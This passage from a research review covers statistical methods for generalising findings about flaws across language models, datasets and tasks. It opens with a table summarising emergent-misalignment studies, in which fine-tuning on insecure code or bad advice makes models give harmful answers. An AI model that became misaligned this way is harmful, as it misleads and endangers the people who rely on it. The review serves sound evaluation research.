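| Insecure code is enough to cause it | Does not apply | In GPT-4o and some open-weight models, but not most of those tested | Depends on the questions |
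| Bad advice causes more misalignment than insecure code | Yes, in several subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Larger models are more susceptible | Code and medical advice | Yes in one study, no clear link in another | The two studies used different measures |
| Harm spreads more by task than by subject | 12 combinations and an artificial language | Qwen, Llama and OLMo | Tested in one study |
| Activations before training partly predict the spread | Yes | Qwen, Gemma and OLMo | Yes, with two methods |
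| Good data restores normal answers | Yes | GPT-4o, Qwen, Llama and OLMo | Not fully, when prompts resemble the bad data |
| Stopping early avoids the flaw at little cost | Code but not medical advice | Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek | Tested in one study |
| Unequal answer lengths can make a model seem immune to renewed misalignment | Mainly financial advice | Tested in one model | Tested with eight questions |

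## Statistical methods for claims about many datasets and models

Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, while insecure code had a clear effect on only five. Statistical methods can sometimes extend such results to untested models, but only under assumptions about how the researchers chose their models and datasets.

### Counting the models that have a flaw

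Suppose a researcher draws five models independently and at random from some population, and all five have the flaw. If a share γ of the population has it, the probability of this result is γ⁵. That comes to 3% if half the population has the flaw and 8% if 60% does. By the usual convention, a 95% lower bound excludes every value of γ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The bound is therefore the value at which γ⁵ = 0.05:

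γ = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

If five models are drawn at random from a population and all of them have the flaw, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of the population has it. If none of the five has the flaw, up to 45% of the population still might.

| Models tested | If all have the flaw, the share is at least | If none has it, the share is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
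| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

The bound never reaches 100%. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2015), a paper about brain scans, concludes that statistics can't show that an effect is present in every member of a population. It proposes calling an effect "typical" if more than half the population has it. A perfect result needs at least five cases to meet this standard, because four out of four gives a bound of only 47%.

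These figures assume that the researcher knows for certain which models have the flaw. In practice, a test on a limited number of questions gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the flaw were absent. If *p* is the largest *p*-value among N models, the paper's formula for the lower bound is

(0.05^(1/N) − p) / (1 − p).

The correction is small when every result is clear. With five models and a largest *p*-value of 0.05, it lowers the bound from 55% to 53%.

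Often only some of the models have the flaw. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, describe a method that estimates the share of a population showing an effect and allows for false positives. They developed it for people but say it also works for deep neural networks. They calculate that finding an effect in 4 of 5 individuals, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50 supports the same lower bound on that share, about 25%. A high proportion in a small sample may therefore support no stronger a claim about the population than a lower proportion in a large sample.

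An average can't replace such a count. Suppose fine-tuning makes 10% of models give harmful answers 30% of the time and has no effect on the rest. The average rate is 3%, and a large enough study will find it significantly above zero, although 90% of models don't have the flaw. The brain-scan paper found this problem in a standard test of averages, which could easily make an effect look typical when only a small minority had it.

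If Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models had been an independent random sample, the lower bound for medical advice would be 78%. But the models came from four families, and related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If models from the same family always behaved alike, the study would have only four independent observations, and the bound would be 47%.

Researchers can make stronger claims about a small, named population. Suppose a researcher lists 12 chatbots, draws five at random and finds the flaw in all five. If only seven of the 12 had the flaw, the probability of that result would be 2.7%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least eight have it. Testing the seven untested chatbots would give the exact number.

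### Counting the datasets on which a flaw appears

A researcher may also want to know how many datasets a model has a flaw on. Testing each dataset separately and counting the *p*-values below 0.05 often gives too high a number, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. If there is no real effect on any of 100 independent datasets, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

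They recommend partial conjunction testing, which asks whether an effect is present on at least u of N datasets. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and, as Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, put it, ignores the u − 1 smallest. The reason is that if only u − 1 effects were real, they could be responsible for the u − 1 smallest values, and all the others would be due to chance. A claim of u effects therefore needs evidence from the remaining N − u + 1 datasets. In the simplest version, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, the adjusted *p*-value is

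(N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎,

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest. The multiplier allows for the number of chances that the remaining datasets had to produce a value that small. Suppose five datasets give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.40:

| Claim | *p*-value | Multiplier | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
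| At least 4 of 5 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| At least 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |

The adjusted value first exceeds 0.05 in the fourth row, so the researcher can claim that the flaw is present on at least three of the five datasets, compared with four by the simple count.

Each adjusted value must also be at least as large as the one before it. With two datasets and *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the formula gives 0.06 and then 0.04, which would seem to support a claim of two effects but not of one. The rule raises the second value to 0.06, so the researcher can't make either claim.

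Dror and colleagues also describe a version based on Fisher's method, which combines all the remaining *p*-values instead of using only the smallest. In the example above it gives 0.007 for three datasets and 0.065 for four, so the conclusion is the same. But it often detects more. When Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven kinds of text, only two *p*-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni version supported a claim about one kind of text, and Fisher's supported a claim about five. Four of the other *p*-values were between 0.08 and 0.10, and that many are unlikely to occur together by chance, even though each is weak evidence alone.

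Fisher's version requires independent datasets. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real effects, about two thirds of them correlated with others. Fisher's version wrongly indicated at least one effect in 23.4% of the simulations, far above the intended maximum of 5%, while the Bonferroni version did so in 4.6%. The Bonferroni version is therefore safer for datasets that share texts or questions. It is also safer for counting how many of several models have a flaw if the models all answered the same questions, because an unusual set of questions can affect every result.

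The Bonferroni version also lets the researcher identify the datasets, in this case the three with the smallest *p*-values, whereas Fisher's version supports only a claim about how many there are.

The direction of each effect needs checking too. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that label parts of speech, MIMICK and an earlier one, in 23 languages. The Bonferroni version identified six languages, and the paper presents such counts as the number of datasets on which one program is better. But its accuracy figures show MIMICK was better in three of the six and worse in the other three. Someone counting datasets with a flaw could make the same mistake by including a dataset on which the model does unusually well.

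Partial conjunction testing treats the datasets as fixed, so finding the flaw in at least three of five datasets doesn't support a conclusion about a sixth. The count also depends on how many questions each dataset contains. An error rate 5 points above normal will usually be significant with 2,000 questions and often won't be with 100, so a dataset left out of the count may still have the flaw.

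### Estimating the size of a flaw

To estimate how large a flaw is across many models and tasks, researchers can use a random-effects model, which treats the tested models and tasks as samples from wider populations. Let y be 100 if an AI model gets a question wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so that the average of y is the error rate in per cent. Each result is then a sum of five parts:

y = μ + M + T + I + E.

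Here μ is the average error rate in the population. M is how far this AI model's error rate differs from that average, and T is the same for the task. I is the interaction, meaning any further difference that is specific to this model on this task. E covers the individual question (the item) and chance in the answer. The last four parts vary randomly around zero with standard deviations σ_M, σ_T, σ_I and σ_E. If a study tests *a* models on *b* tasks with *n* items each, the variance of its overall average is

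σ_M²/a + σ_T²/b + σ_I²/(ab) + σ_E²/(abn).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the study's average is likely to be from μ.

Take an invented flaw with an average error rate of 20% and standard deviations of 8 points between models, 6 between tasks, 4 for the interaction and 40 for items. The last figure is large because each answer is either right or wrong, and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. With two models, three tasks and 500 items per task, the variance is

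64/2 + 36/3 + 16/6 + 1600/3000 = 47.2,

and the standard error is 6.9 points. Other designs give the following results:

| Models | Tasks | Items per task | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 500 | 3,000 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 24 | 500 | 24,000 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 500 | 48,000 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 31 | 2,976 | 3.2 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only two models and three tasks. The last design needs no more answers than the first but has less than half the standard error. In practice it might still take more work, because it requires preparing eight tasks and getting access to 12 models.

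The right standard error also depends on which models and tasks the claim covers. For the first design, it is 0.7 points if the claim covers just those two models on those three tasks, because then only the items count as a sample. It is 3.9 points if the claim covers the same two models on tasks of this kind in general, and the full 6.9 points if it covers models and tasks in general. Reporting 0.7 points for the broadest claim makes the result look almost ten times as precise as it is.

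The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends making this choice explicit. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the benchmark's questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Using results from 22 language models, NIST shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

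In real data, the main source of uncertainty varies from test to test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety test in which three AI judges decided whether chatbots' answers were harmful. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions, would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

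On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Adding questions would therefore help there, although it would make little difference in the invented example. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of variance before deciding what to add.

### Estimating variation from a few models

To calculate the standard errors in the table, the researcher must know the four standard deviations. The variation between models is usually the hardest to estimate, because few studies test many models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, illustrates this with simulated data. Three models grade 120 pieces of writing, five times with each of four versions of the instructions. Even with 7,200 grades, the 95% confidence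 interval for the variance in how strict the models were ran from 0.020 to 4.136, so the upper end was about 200 times the lower.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptive and not to generalise beyond those models. But in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) report that a mixed-effects model, which combines fixed and random factors, can find effects in a population of language models even with small samples. They used this method to study how hate-speech detection differs between two languages. The two positions may not conflict, because it takes fewer models to detect a difference that nearly all of them share than to measure how much they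 vary.

Treating the models as a random factor is not enough to make a result general. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how conversation memory affected errors in six models. It treated the models first as fixed and then as a sample from a wider population, and describes the second analysis as more conservative. The effect was still strong in the second analysis, with about a sixfold change in the odds of one kind of error. But that analysis let only the overall error rate vary between models and assumed that memory had the same effect on all of them.

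To support a claim that an effect holds for models in general, an analysis has to let the effect vary from model to model, which statisticians call a random slope. This would matter for emergent misalignment, since training on insecure code changed some models a great deal and others hardly at all. An analysis that assumed the same effect in every model would make the average look much more certain than it is.

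### Predicting the next model

A person choosing a chatbot needs to know how large the flaw will be in that chatbot, not in the average one. Even if μ were known exactly, the next model could still be well above or below it. For studies of medical treatments, where the same problem arises, *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for a prediction interval:

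μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here μ̂ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies. The multiplier t comes from a *t* distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. It is larger when there are few studies, because τ is then less certain.

Treating each AI model as a study gives a rough answer for the invented flaw. With 12 models and eight tasks, the 95% interval for the average error rate is 20 ± 6 points, or 14% to 26%. The interval for the next model is 20 ± 19 points, or 1% to 39% (τ = 8, SE = 3.2, t = 2.23). Testing hundreds of models would estimate the average precisely, but the interval for the next model would still be about 4% to 36%. A flaw can therefore be well established for models in general and still be severe in one product and slight in another.

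The formula assumes that the sizes of the flaw follow a normal distribution. The results for emergent misalignment don't fit this assumption, since Domingues and colleagues found a large effect in some models and almost none in others. When only some models have a flaw, the share of affected models is more useful than an average and an interval.

The prediction also covers only models similar to those already tested. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* explains that the new study must be similar enough to have qualified for the original analysis. The formal condition is exchangeability, which roughly means that there is no reason in advance to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. A new generation of AI models often fails this condition. For example, a researcher who has measured a flaw in 12 chatbots that answer immediately has good reason to expect a different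 result from a model that reasons at length first.

### Generalizability theory and agent leaderboards

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to find out how much a person's test result depends on conditions such as the particular questions, the examiner or the day, which they call facets. The theory uses the same kinds of variance as a random-effects model, but usually to find out whether the candidates would rank in the same order under other conditions. Researchers first decide what the scores should distinguish, such as candidates or AI models. They then estimate the variance from each facet and calculate how reliable the ranking would be with more questions or examiners.

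In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights or fixing software. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Their main data were 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by agents built from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted the same model with different amounts of reasoning as separate models.

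If the aim is to rank the underlying models on one benchmark, their formula for reliability is

σ_M² / [σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_E²/(n_T n_S)].

The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. In the denominator, σ_MT² is the variance from different models doing well on different tasks, σ_MS² is the same for scaffolds, and σ_E² is the remaining variance. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are n_T and n_S. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same under other conditions, and 0 means the scores contain no lasting information about the order. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect the reliability, because it leaves the order unchanged.

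The reliability of these rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, each with its own scaffold. The same leaderboard can therefore be reliable for choosing a finished agent but unreliable for comparing the underlying models.

Adding tasks would not solve the problem, because σ_MS²/n_S stays the same as n_T grows, while two other terms in the denominator shrink to zero. Hardy and colleagues calculate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

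They also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two scaffolds if both used the same tasks, and the estimated agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Across all nine benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that which tasks an agent solved depended more on its scaffold than on its model. An agent's failure on one task is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in its model unless the same model also fails with other scaffolds.

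These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of programming problems, only one of the 13 models was tested with both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' method can still produce an estimate in such cases, but the estimate relies heavily on prior assumptions. The general conclusion that scaffolds matter is much better supported than the figure for any one benchmark.

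Using more benchmarks improved the projected reliability of a general ranking more than using more tasks did. For the same total number of tasks, reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. The adjusted ranking also agreed better with each of four other agent benchmarks than a simple average of the scores did, though each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

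Reliability can be low even when every model has the flaw. If all models had it to the same degree, σ_M² would be zero and so would the reliability, because there would be no differences between them to rank. The 100 copies of BERT that almost always failed on passive sentences come close to this case. A ranking can also be reliable when the estimate of the average is imprecise. In the invented example with two models and three tasks, the reliability of the ranking is 0.91, yet the standard error of the average is 6.9 points. Large differences between models make them easier to rank but make their average harder to estimate from a small sample.

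### Whether models and questions are random samples

Many of these calculations treat the tested models or questions as random draws from a population. In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Yarkoni argues that researchers rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as random factors, even when they clearly want to generalise about them. This mistake, a wider form of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, can greatly increase the number of false positives.

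*Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, a commentary on Yarkoni's article, objects that researchers choose such materials, often for reasons connected with the result, rather than drawing them at random. Adding a random effect to the analysis doesn't change how researchers chose them.

The objection applies to some parts of a study of AI models more than others. Researchers can use a program to generate test items at random, as Ball and colleagues did with their lists of fruits, and random seeds are random by design. Researchers can also generate many wordings of a question and draw from them, though they have to decide which wordings to allow. But they don't draw AI models at random from all those that developers could build.

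Even a huge collection of models isn't a random sample. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. Treating these related models as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and gives the most popular families too much influence.

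A biased sample can make the lower bound from the start of this section badly wrong. Suppose 20% of all models have a flaw, and these are exactly the models derived from one popular pre-trained model. A researcher who tests five of them will find the flaw every time and calculate that at least 55% of all models have it, with no sign in the results that this is wrong. In a random sample, the chance that all five models have the flaw would be only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

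Random effects can still show how uncertain a general claim would be if the tested models resembled a random sample. A biased choice of models adds to this uncertainty. Researchers can include known systematic differences between models, such as size or release date, as separate factors in the analysis. For example, an average over all sizes would have hidden the U-shaped pattern on some inverse scaling tasks.

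Researchers can also treat the models as fixed. Messing does so for AI judges because researchers usually select them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of judges. Kishore recommends treating models as random if the conclusion is about capable language models in general, and as fixed if it concerns only the set that the researcher used. When there are too few models to estimate the variation well, researchers can report the wide intervals, use Bayesian methods, or treat the models as fixed and limit their claims to those models.

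Whether models are treated as a random or a fixed factor can change the result. In Kishore's simulated data, the same grades had a reliability of 0.93 with models as a random factor and 0.98 with models as a fixed factor. When the three models disagreed about which pieces of writing were better, the first calculation treated the disagreement as error, and the second treated it as part of what the panel was measuring. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about how this panel grades.

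Neither figure shows that the grades are right. In the simulation, Kishore made all three models favour longer pieces of writing more than human graders did. This bias raised the measured reliability because the models gave extra marks to the same pieces. The combined grades also passed the usual checks of agreement with human graders. Kishore could detect the bias only by comparing the length of each piece with the gap between the models' grades and the human ones.
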